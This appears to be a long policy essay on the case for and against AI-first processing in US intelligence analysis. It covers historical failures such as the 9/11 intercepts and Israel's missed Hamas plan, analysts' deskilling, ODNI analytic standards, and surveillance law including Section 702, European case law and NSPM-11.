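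Readers would have learned less from the messages than the wording suggests. NSA analysts were not certain who was speaking. Hayden testified that the messages gave no details of the time, place or nature of what might happen, and no indication that aircraft would be used as weapons. The agency had already passed on more than 30 warnings that summer that something was imminent, and none had matched a later attack. Hayden also mentioned that assassins had just killed Ahmad Shah Massoud, the leader of Afghanistan's Northern Alliance, which gave people in the region another reason to talk about great events.

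Officials said afterwards that translating the messages on September 10 would not have prevented the attacks. Their agencies were under investigation, and Senator Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, told reporters that prompt translation might have been very useful. Still, the officials' point is persuasive, because a duty officer could not have learned from either message which airport to close or whom to arrest.

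An analyst who could see the messages alongside the Phoenix memo and information about Moussaoui's arrest and the two al-Qaeda associates in the United States might have taken "tomorrow" more seriously. The committees concluded that no one will ever know what would have happened if the agencies had made more connections. But the case supports the argument for combining files more than the argument for speed.

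The NSA's leaders took it as a reason to modernise faster. Hayden testified that three weeks earlier the agency had awarded a contract worth nearly $300 million for TRAILBLAZER, a project to "revolutionize" how it produced signals intelligence. The agency later abandoned the project.

### From a faster cycle to a continuous system

Schmidt later founded SCSP, which has carried the commission's argument forward. SCSP published *Intelligence Innovation* in April 2024, after a year and a half of work by its intelligence panel. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, a joint project with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), followed that September.

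Chatbots had appeared since the commission reported, so the September study looks at uses of AI across an analyst's whole workflow. It urges leaders to insist on automating portions of that work and to build teams of people and machines, which is milder than telling them to automate everything possible. But the hoped-for savings include time spent reviewing analysis, when a colleague or editor would otherwise notice a mistake, so saving an hour there may do more harm than saving an hour on transcription.

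Other proposals would eliminate the sequence of stages. In a conventional cycle, an item waits at each stage, and the final report starts to go out of date as soon as it is released. A continuous system would instead keep updating an estimate, such as the likelihood that missiles are moving towards the border. When the officers' call came in, the software would translate it, raise the estimate, request a photograph of the yard, and revise the estimate again once the photograph arrived. People would choose the questions, set limits on what the system could do, and audit its work.

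*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, comes close to this. It proposes teams of human experts and AI systems that work on real-time data and keep refining their strategies as new intelligence arrives. The teams would also design subtle interventions to shape an adversary's behaviour and adapt them according to the results. Such a team would be difficult to audit, because if the adversary moved its missiles, for example, the auditor would have to work out whether the team had predicted the move or provoked it.

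By 2026 senior CIA figures were describing a similar division of labour, as Ellis did when he forecast teams of AI agents. At the event where Ellis spoke, former deputy director David Cohen argued that AI is fundamentally redefining all-source analysis. SCSP also reports a more cautious view from Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, who explained how AI could reduce a flood of data to a manageable amount but wanted agencies to keep a human in the loop.

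The Cipher Brief's *Case for analytic tradecraft reform* suggests a narrower way to keep people accountable. Analysts already have to test their conclusions against competing explanations by checking how well the evidence fits each one, which is slow by hand. Software could do this for many more explanations, under standards that all the agencies share, while a person remained responsible for the conclusion.

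A standing estimate would still be harder to audit than a report. Suppose the estimated chance of a missile movement was 40 percent at nine o'clock and 70 percent at noon, and an official acted on the estimate at eleven. To judge that decision later, an auditor would need the eleven o'clock version and the items behind it, so the system would have to save every version with its evidence. An auditor who examined only the changes would still miss an intercepted call that should have raised the estimate but didn't.

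### What became of the 2025 goals

The commission wanted the intelligence community to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that staff would have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software they needed to use AI at each stage. This target was more modest than the language around it. Agencies were to start automating immediately, and fusion would come later. Official secrecy prevents an exact assessment of whether they met the target, but the public record allows a rough one.

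| What NSCAI wanted | Public evidence by autumn 2026 | Achieved by 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools available at each stage | Agencies describe tools for much of the cycle, but the CIA expects AI coworkers on all its analytic platforms only by about 2028 | Partly |
| AI processing of all data before an analyst sees it | Officials describe heavy use of AI, but not complete coverage | Not shown |
| Dissemination without manual handling | NGA was circulating some products untouched by human hands in June 2025 | For some products |
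| A machine-readable version of every product | The Cipher Brief describes tradecraft standards as still rooted in the "analog text era" | Apparently not |
| One continuous all-source pipeline | Maven Smart System combines many kinds of data for military planners, which is a small part of the idea | Not due until 2030 |

The commission had warned of barriers in budgets, data sharing and technical standards, and called the shortage of technical talent the greatest impediment to being ready by 2025. The CIA's "data sprint" in June 2026 suggests that the agency was still standardizing its data a year after the deadline.

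The agencies have therefore taken the plan's steps out of order. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, while the shared formats and standards that the commission wanted as their foundation remain unfinished.

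## The case for keeping people in the analysis

Most people who resist this trend would let software sort, translate and even draft. But they want a person to decide what the material means, how far to trust each source and what to tell the policymaker, and to answer for the conclusion if it proves wrong. An analyst could start from items the software flagged, or correct a draft it wrote. These critics object to reports that a senior officer merely signs off, or that people examine only after release.

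In its 2020 brief, CSIS divided the work by type of question. Machines are most useful for establishing *what* is happening, such as how many trains have reached the border. Experts are better at explaining *why*, because a foreign leader's motives depend on history, personality and context. People would still explain what events mean for US policy. The brief predates software that can write a plausible page about a general's motives in seconds, but CSIS expected machines to improve at such questions. CSIS also conceded that tools using open sources might even substitute for analysts in long-range political and economic forecasting, where the agencies' record is mixed.

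British researchers take a similar position. *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, by Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld, recommends AI as a "co-pilot" that frees busy analysts to use their expertise and tacit knowledge. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, by Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), looks more closely at who is responsible for the result. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, requested the paper from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. It says that whoever produces an assessment must evaluate the accuracy and error rates of any AI behind it. But it also warns that refusing to use AI could breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage, because analysts would miss patterns in material they had no time to read.

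At the CIA, Ellis has promised that AI will not do analysts' thinking, but others there set less clear limits. *Emergent Intelligence*, by two CIA strategists and a retired officer, calls for people to verify AI's output and make the final decisions. In the last phase of its plan, however, AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence an adversary, which would leave officers little chance to make the final decision before the software acts.

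### Misjudging what is already in hand

The main historical argument for this view is that agencies fail more often because they misread information than because they lack it. *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* (Skiadas, 2025) quotes Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who studied analysts' biases, as saying that major failures are "usually due to analysis errors rather than collection failures".

Faster processing would not have settled the disagreement among US intelligence agencies in 2002 over Iraq's weapons programme. The agencies knew that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were parts for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were for artillery rockets.

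Heuer's comparison doesn't quite fit the dispute over automation, though. He contrasted analysis with collection, but the NSA had already collected the Arabic messages of September 10, 2001 and had not yet translated them. Inquiries probably undercount failures of that kind, because investigators can find a memo that an official ignored but will seldom find the one important call among millions that nobody transcribed. Misjudgement may well explain most of the failures we know about, but nobody can say whether it explains most of the others.

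### The Hamas plan that Israel held

On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack from Gaza into southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that the document was about 40 pages long and that Israeli officials had code-named it "Jericho Wall". It described a rocket barrage, drones that would knock out cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot, but it gave no date. Officials who read it judged that Hamas was not capable of such an attack.

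According to the same report, a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned colleagues in July 2023 that a recent Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary and suggested waiting.

Official inquiries later confirmed the broad outline. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that its intelligence officers had received information about plans for a large attack over several years and had judged them unrealistic. They believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that a large ground invasion was unlikely. The night before the attack, they noticed unusual signs, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, but found harmless explanations for them. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported the following month that it had held versions of the plan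 from 2018 and 2022 but had not turned them into a scenario to prepare for. Because both organisations were investigating themselves, their admissions of failure are more credible than their excuses.

Collection, processing and circulation had all worked for the plan itself, but the people who read this fairly accurate description of the attack decided that it would not happen.

Supporters of machine-first processing can draw the opposite lesson, because human judgement was what failed. Software could have broken the plan into steps, such as drone attacks on the cameras or practice raids on a mock village, and compared every new report with that list. CSIS made a similar suggestion, writing that AI could surface reports that analysts had discounted because they trusted a few sources. By the summer of 2023 the list might have shown several matches, even if a colonel had repeatedly dismissed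 them.

It's a fair reply, but the analyst in Unit 8200 had already made the match. She needed a superior who would act on it, and an automated alert could have gone to the same superiors. Software might also have repeated their mistake. If engineers had trained it on officers' past ratings, it would have learned to rank documents like Jericho Wall low. An agency that watches an armed group for years will also collect plans that never lead to an attack, and a system that kept flagging all of them could exhaust its readers with false alarms.

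Still, a running list of matches is harder to dismiss than one analyst's email, and an official outside the chain of command could have asked to see it. The case is good evidence for using software to keep a rejected warning visible, but only weak evidence that software would have identified the correct warning.

### How analysts learn a subject

The analyst who recognised the exercise already knew the plan well. Analysts gain much of such knowledge by going through raw material, most of it dull. A junior linguist who hears three hundred calls about weddings and weekend leave learns how a particular colonel talks when nothing is happening, which she couldn't learn from only the ten calls that software ranks highest.

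A linguist whose routine work is automated may later have to review what the software produces. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Automation takes away the routine work through which operators keep up their skills, but still depends on those skills when something goes wrong. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. An intelligence agency could therefore get good results from human review for a decade and discover the loss of skill only when its older linguists retired.

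Medicine offers some evidence that skills can fade faster than that. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so a difference between the two groups of patients may account for some of the drop. Finding a growth on a screen is also more like counting railway wagons than judging a general's intentions. It is reasonable to argue that analysts' skills could fade too, but the argument is still an inference from other professions.

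The case for keeping people in the analysis relies on the reviewer's expertise. CETaS's earlier study of human-machine teaming, summarised in UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, found that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise data, but that much depends on the analyst's expertise. *Emergent Intelligence* likewise counts judgement among the skills that officers must cultivate, but it would move them away from the manual collection and processing through which many of them acquired it.

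Agencies could protect the skill without giving up the software. Hughes and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year by taking over tasks such as transcription and research. If she spent five of those days reading unsorted traffic, she would still save more than 40. But her managers will probably want her to spend the time on other work.

### When the question changes

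An item's importance depends on what the reader wants to know, which can change after software has ranked the item. If the White House asks in March whether missiles are moving towards the border, a filter will give a low rank to a call about late bread deliveries to a barracks. If the White House then asks in May how many soldiers the barracks holds, that call becomes one of the best clues, and a linguist who heard it in March might remember it.

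But she might not, and a computer can search a stored archive again in minutes. The argument is therefore strongest where software has deleted the item or never collected it, and weaker where agencies keep everything and can run new queries.

But someone has to think of the new query. Analysts sometimes do because they have read something nobody asked for, such as a complaint about bread for four thousand men at a base that supposedly holds one thousand. Personalised filters could make this rarer. CSIS proposed recommendation software that learns an analyst's preferences from her portfolio and search history. Such software would usually be convenient, but it would probably have sent fewer reports about ground attacks to an Israeli analyst who had stopped reading about them.

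### Someone to question

Readers usually have questions that a report doesn't cover. A minister who learns that missiles are probably moving may ask whether the source has been wrong before, or what would change the analyst's mind. One contributor to The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, thinks the best intelligence work is often an "analytic email or phone call to the customer".

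From June 2023 to January 2024, Hughes and colleagues studied British officials' attitudes to AI through interviews, focus groups and a simulated scenario for senior decision-makers. The decision-makers generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes, which is close to the division CSIS drew. They also trusted AI-based findings more when other, interpretable sources supported them. The study doesn't establish that AI was less accurate about causes, only that decision-makers had less confidence in it, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

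Software can answer follow-up questions too. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical ambassador who has 30 minutes before meeting his foreign counterpart and uses them to query a constantly updated system and test an assumption against other scenarios. He can do this at an hour when an analyst on another continent may be asleep. But if he asks the system why it reached its conclusion, it will generate a plausible explanation that may not describe how it produced the first answer. Human analysts also rationalise, but they have reputations to protect. An analyst who assures the ambassador that a source is sound knows he will remember her assurance if the source turns out to be a fraud, so she has a reason to mention her doubts.

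### Directive 203, standard by standard

US intelligence agencies have their own definition of good analysis. *Analytic Standards* (2015), Directive 203 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), contains nine tradecraft standards. The table gives our judgements, not official findings, about which of these current language models could satisfy. "Imitate" means that software can write text that looks compliant, although the reasoning the standard calls for may not have taken place.

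| Standard | Can software meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Imitate | It can list sources and repeat their descriptions, but may not know why an informant would lie |
| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | Partly | It can use the approved terms, but someone must test whether its probabilities are right |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Imitate | The assumptions it lists may not be those that shaped its answer |
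| 4. Analyse alternatives | Largely | It can generate and compare many explanations |
| 5. Show relevance to the customer and address implications | Needs a person | Someone must know what the reader is about to decide |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | Yes | A reader can check the argument on the page |
| 7. Explain changes from earlier judgements | Largely | It can compare a draft with every earlier report |
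| 8. Make accurate judgements | Sometimes | Later events can show how often it is right |
| 9. Use effective visuals | Yes | It can draw maps and charts from checked data |

Sourcing is hard to automate because some of what matters about a source may never be written down. Under the directive, analysts should describe a source's access, motivation and possible bias, as well as any sign of deception. Suppose an informant reports missiles on a train. Software can copy "usually reliable" from his file, but his case officer may know that he has just asked for more money and tends to bring dramatic news when he does. Software can use this if she writes it down, but she may not think to do so until a colleague asks.

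The directive gives each approved term for uncertainty a range. "Likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Enforcing the vocabulary is easy, but to check whether software uses it accurately, an agency would have to collect a hundred past judgements that the software had called likely and see whether between 55 and 80 of them came true. People's judgements need the same test, and people don't always use the official terms. The contributor to The Cipher Brief who praised the phone call says that only a tiny percentage of the assessments he or she handled used the directive's framework.

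The standard on assumptions is the easiest to meet in wording only. A model may write that its judgement assumes the general is loyal. If a reviewer changes that assumption and the model still reaches the same conclusion, the judgement probably didn't depend on it. Analysts can also list assumptions that play no part in their reasoning. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that tradecraft may become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise".

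The same article criticizes the placement of relevance to the decision-maker, which comes fifth of nine, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. Relevance is arguably where people have the clearest advantage over software. An analyst who briefs an official every week may know that the official must choose on Thursday between sending a warning and sending troops, and that he misunderstood her last report. Software could use such facts if someone recorded them, but officials tend to be careful about what they put in writing.

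Under the directive's accuracy standard, the message a customer receives should also be the one "the analyst intended to send". A report that no analyst wrote or read has no intended message to compare with the one received. A person's involvement therefore matters even for accuracy, where it seems it should matter least because a forecast is right or wrong whoever made it.

The nine tradecraft standards together make up one of five broader standards. Two of the others, timeliness and the use of all available sources, favour machines. Under the directive, objectivity requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and it is doubtful that current software has such awareness. Independence from politics favours people for a more practical reason. An analyst pressured to change a judgement can refuse, or complain to the analytic ombuds, an official who hears such concerns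 in confidence. A drafting tool will usually write whichever version its user requests, and it won't report the request unless designed to.

The standards do not mention AI. An official summary, *IC Analytic Standards*, dates their latest revision to June 2023. The agencies' main addition since then is a separate order, Directive 505, published in amended form as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It makes staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis derived from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the software's recommendations. Where relevant, AI must also allow them to follow Directive 203. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. They are exempt when operations, security or the protection of sources prevents this, which could cover a great deal of secret work.

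Directive 505 makes someone answerable for a report, but that does not by itself require anyone to read it. Collins describes a June 2026 memorandum on faster adoption of AI, but it is unclear whether it changes any of these duties. According to ExecutiveGov, a narrower standard covers how to cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI. Analysts still lack a settled way to state their confidence in a machine's finding or to distinguish its synthesis from their own judgement. The Cipher Brief lists both among the open questions raised by Ellis's account of analysts' experiments, and argues that the agencies should redesign their standards rather than abandon them.

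### The nineteen reports the CIA withdrew or revised

Work that people write and review also attracts accusations of poor tradecraft. On February 20, 2026, CIA director Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products that, according to the CIA (2026), fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of finished reports produced over a decade, and an internal review led by Ellis reached the same conclusion. The CIA released redacted versions of three, on women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. These three date from 2015 to 2021, before analysts had modern chatbots.

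Critics say the retraction was itself political. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, cites reports that former officials who read the three assessments found no bias or shoddy tradecraft, and thought the subjects reflected the priorities of earlier administrations. He notes that the board includes Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings on foreign interference in the 2016 election. He also argues that events have supported the extremism report, which warned that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber, a woman who did both for a white supremacist network, to 30 years in prison.

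Stabile's case is persuasive for the report he examines, but a correct forecast doesn't prove that every paragraph met the standards. The other 16 of the 19 products remain secret. The count of 19 also can't be used as an error rate for human analysis, because the CIA's statement doesn't explain how the board chose its hundreds of reports or what it counted as a failure.

The episode is a problem for defenders of human review whichever side is right. If the CIA's leaders are right, the original reviewers approved 19 faulty products, at least one of which stood for 11 years. If the critics are right, later reviewers condemned sound work for political reasons. Using software for the review would not remove the danger of political interference, because the same officials could set its definition of bias.

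## The case for limiting what machines may read, and the law behind it

Supporters of machine-first processing and defenders of human analysis both assume that an agency may run software over whatever it has lawfully collected. Civil-liberties groups dispute this because they regard software reading the data as a search in itself.

For years, the NSA's "upstream" programme used equipment on internet cables to scan private messages, including their text, for the email addresses of foreign targets. In 2015 the ACLU sued on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and several other groups. It argued that copying and scanning the messages was a search of everyone who sent them, including people whose messages the NSA didn't keep. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether a machine's scan counts as a search.

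In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's address, and in 2024 Congress took away its power to resume. This is probably the closest US law has come to limiting what an intelligence agency's machines may read. But the limit applies only to collection, and no similar rule stops a model from reading messages the NSA has already stored.

Civil-liberties groups also worry that cost will limit surveillance less than it once did. Governments used to have to pay people to listen to wiretaps, which limited how many people they could overhear. In a letter to congressional leaders in November 2026, more than two dozen groups argued that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

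### Posner's defence of the computer

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, published the best-known defence of machine reading in the Washington Post in December 2005, days after The New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. Posner argued that collection and processing by machine cannot in themselves invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought sifting by computer protects privacy, since it keeps most private messages from intelligence officers. In his view, the only good reason to stop people from inspecting what the computer picked out was fear that an administration would use it against its political enemies.

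His point works well for the 1,000 intercepted calls in the earlier example if linguists would otherwise have listened to all of them, because the software cuts the number of unimportant conversations they overhear from 990 to 42. But an agency with time for only 50 calls would overhear about as many unimportant conversations with or without the software. And once software makes screening easy, the agency has a reason to screen a million calls. At the same rates, the software would flag 50,000 calls, 42,000 of them unimportant.

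Critics also reply that privacy protects people from more than embarrassment. Daniel Solove, a law professor who discussed Posner's argument in a 2007 essay, compared the harm to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a bureaucracy decides a man's fate using information he cannot see. A mistaken match might lead software to request more of a woman's calls or add her name to a list for questioning at airports, and she would have no way to correct the mistake. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in 2014 that people don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it cannot remember the details or tell anyone. A computer can do both, and the people who run it can change its instructions later.

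Posner had in mind computers that looked for names, addresses and telephone numbers. A language model can infer from an ordinary call that the speaker is pregnant or about to leave her husband, and it can record this in a sentence that any officer could find later. How much the software intrudes therefore depends largely on what it keeps. A model that reads a call, finds nothing of interest and saves nothing intrudes very little. If it saves a summary of every call, it creates a file on everyone whose calls it processes, and Posner's argument doesn't cover this well, because people can read the file.

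Fear of being monitored can change behaviour too. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, reported in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the agency's programmes in June 2013. But readers had just learned about spying by both people and machines, so the study can't show that machine reading alone would have deterred them.

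Courts have reached different answers in comparable cases. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that a police dog sniffing the outside of a car during a lawful traffic stop does not carry out a search, because the sniff reveals only illegal drugs. This reasoning would favour software that can answer only a single narrow question, but a language model that summarises a conversation reveals far more. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a stricter view in 2018, in a case about police cameras that read the number plates of passing cars, compared them with a wanted list, and immediately deleted any that did not match. The court had held in 2008 that such a deletion left the driver's rights untouched, but it now held that the check itself interfered with the rights of every driver, including those whose plates did not match.

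### When information counts as collected

Intelligence law mostly regulates particular events, such as collecting a message or searching for one, so the timing of those events matters a great deal. A US Defense Department regulation from 1982 counted information as "collected" only when an employee of a defence intelligence agency had received it for use in official duties. Data acquired electronically counted as collected only once the agency had processed it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore hold unprocessed recordings of a million calls without having "collected" any of them under the regulation.

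This way of speaking confused people outside the agencies. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". After Snowden's disclosures he compared the NSA's holdings to a library, and said that to him collection meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it. He later apologised to the Senate intelligence committee for his answer to Wyden, which he called clearly erroneous.

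The department's 2016 manual, which replaced the older definition, treats information as collected when a defence intelligence agency receives it, whether or not the agency retains it. The manual excludes information that only momentarily passes through an agency's computer system. After collecting information about Americans, the agency has a limited time to decide whether it has grounds to retain it permanently. A separate annex sets further rules for signals intelligence.

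Machine-first processing would make the 1982 definition almost unworkable. A model that transcribed every call overnight would turn all of them into intelligible form, so the agency would have collected them all. But a lawyer could equally argue that the agency had not collected any of them, because no employee would have received them for use.

The 2016 definition avoids this puzzle because the agency has already collected each call by the time the model reads it. Having a model summarise a recording therefore doesn't change the agency's legal position under the definition, so long as the agency meets the other rules on keeping and using the information. If software analysed calls as they streamed through and saved a list of the speakers without keeping the recordings, the calls might fall within the exclusion for passing data, although the list probably would not.

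### Section 702 and what counts as a query

The most important US rules on looking at stored messages are in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, with the help of American communications companies. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that there are hundreds of thousands of targets a year and that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the material. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same databases.

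Since 2018 the act has defined a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve such communications from storage. When an officer searches with an American's name or email address, the agency must keep a record of the term, and FBI staff also need approval and a written justification.

These rules assume that someone enters a search term. Suppose instead that a model reads the previous day's messages every night under a standing instruction to report anything about missile movements. One morning its report quotes an email from a freight broker in Ohio to a foreign railway official. An analyst who reads the report sees an American's email without having searched for an American. The extra conditions would have applied if the analyst had searched for the broker by name. The standing instruction may itself be a query, since it uses terms to retrieve messages, but it doesn't name him, so the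 conditions would probably not apply.

This problem already arises with simpler software. In March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the Section 702 programme each year, objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of surveillance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy article, says that staff could use the filters to narrow the results of a broad query to particular people, and that the agencies didn't log this as a query.

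The same article quotes the FBI director's claim that more than 99 percent of the bureau's queries are compliant. Such a figure would leave out unlogged uses of a filter. WIRED reported that the administration's own deadline for releasing the ruling passed on September 13, but the ruling remains secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the court's reasoning goes. If narrowing a set of results to one American's messages is a query, using a model to pick out the same person's messages from the whole database should presumably count as one too. Ranking messages by subject is a harder case, because the software doesn't single anyone out by name.

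Machine reading could also protect Americans under some of the existing rules. The NSA's published procedures generally require it to destroy purely domestic communications promptly "upon recognition". A model could recognise a call between two people in Texas and delete it before a linguist listened to it. A complete ban on machine reading would prevent this.

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues. The law allows it until the court's latest approval expires on March 17, 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* relays testimony from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that the lapse has not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. It also describes a bill that the House passed in April and the Senate voted against taking up in June. The bill would require FBI attorneys to approve searches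 for Americans' information and Clayton's office to review every such search monthly. Both safeguards apply only once someone searches, so neither would affect a model that reads the messages beforehand.

In November the administration was pressing Congress to renew the law before Democratic majorities took over in January. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the new Congress would probably impose stronger warrant requirements for searches about Americans. Many privacy groups want those requirements, partly because of past abuses. The November letter lists searches aimed at protesters, members of Congress, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. These searches come close to the misuse against political opponents that Posner thought would justify limits. But officials chose to run them, so they are a stronger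 argument for tighter control of queries than for limiting what software may read.

### The European Court's four stages

European human rights law doesn't depend on a single moment of collection or search. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2021 on bulk interception by GCHQ. Campaign groups and journalists had brought the case after Snowden's disclosures. The court divided bulk interception into four stages:

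1. the agency intercepts communications and keeps them for an initial period;
2. it applies selectors, such as email addresses, to what it has kept;
3. analysts examine the selected material;
4. the agency retains and uses the result, which may include sharing it.

The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage, and that the interference grows as the process goes on. Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not particularly serious. Safeguards are needed most towards the end, when an analyst examines what someone wrote. The court also held that the right can cover coded material that only a computer can make intelligible. Posner's argument that machines cannot interfere with privacy therefore fails in European law, though the court agreed with him that human examination is more serious.

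Bulk interception remained lawful in principle, but the court found three faults in the British system. A minister, rather than a body independent of the government, had authorised the warrants. Warrant applications did not specify the categories of selectors, and GCHQ did not need prior internal authorisation to use selectors linked to an identifiable person. Parliament had by then replaced the law governing that system with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires judicial commissioners to approve bulk warrants.

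A language model that reads every message does not fit neatly into these stages. It works at the point where the court expected a computer to match addresses, but it does much of what the court expected from an analyst, such as working out what a message means and describing it. A government could reasonably argue that the model is just an elaborate selector if it gives each message a yes or no and keeps nothing else. If the model writes summaries or assesses the people involved, the better view is that the third stage has already begun for every message. The court has not ruled on this.

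The safeguards for selectors would also need to change. A judge can review a category such as "email addresses of suspected arms dealers", and perhaps a written instruction to a model. But a classifier trained on analysts' past choices has no list of terms to put in a warrant, and it may be impossible to state exactly what it selects.

### What NSPM-11 requires

In the United States, the newest general rules come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and has four "pillars". Adoption means making the most advanced models widely available without delay, and adaptation means tailoring commercial or open-source technology to the work. Assurance means agencies must use testing and other measures to make sure their AI is reliable,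 robust, steerable and controllable. Accountability means commanders and agency heads answer for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

The memorandum replaces National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its "associated guidance", which included a framework of prohibited and high-impact uses of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

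| Subject | NSM-25's framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Banned specific uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights | Bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" |
| Intelligence reports based solely on AI | Allowed only with a sufficient warning to the reader | No specific rule |
| Testing | Risk assessments and realistic tests for high-impact uses | Testing and evaluation for AI across the national security agencies |
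| Human oversight | Required for decisions based on high-impact AI | Leaders are accountable, with no required review point |
| Public or internal records | Annual inventories of high-impact uses | Reporting rules left to a later policy |

The older framework allowed an agency to send out a report that no person had written or read, as long as the reader could tell, so it was less strict than its reputation might suggest. The CIA's autonomous report and NGA's labelled products could both have complied. NSPM-11's testing duty is also broader in one respect, because it isn't limited to high-impact uses.

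But the framework made agencies identify their riskiest uses in advance and put people in charge of them. NSPM-11 leaves that to later policies. Its only reference to "human oversight" is in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The memorandum defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which an agency could do after a report had gone out. Nothing in the text would stop a model from reading every stored message, or a report from reaching the president before anyone else had read it.

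The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. That is somewhat harsh, since the memorandum explicitly bans unlawful surveillance and names who must enforce the ban. But the ban adds little to existing law. A model's reading may well be lawful if it is neither a new act of collection nor a query about an American, and in that case the memorandum permits it.

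### What followed the September and October deadlines

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, a plan for computing resources, and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The tasks due within 120 days, by October 3, included faster procurement, shared exchanges of data and models, a strategy for managing AI risks, and standard methods for testing AI.

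None of these documents appears to have become public by late November. The annex is classified, and the memorandum requires the White House to review the risk strategy, and in some cases the testing methods, before publication. Officials may therefore have met the deadlines without the public knowing. The governance policy matters most for intelligence analysis, because it could restore a duty of human review or leave the matter to each agency. It is unclear whether Directive 505, which requires agencies to disclose AI's role in their products, counts as guidance that NSPM-11 rescinded.

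Collins presents the NSA's restructuring as part of the agencies' response to the memorandum, and reports that the CIA has renamed its digital innovation directorate and opened an office to deal with technology companies. These organisational changes may speed up the adoption of AI, but they don't establish who must read which material.

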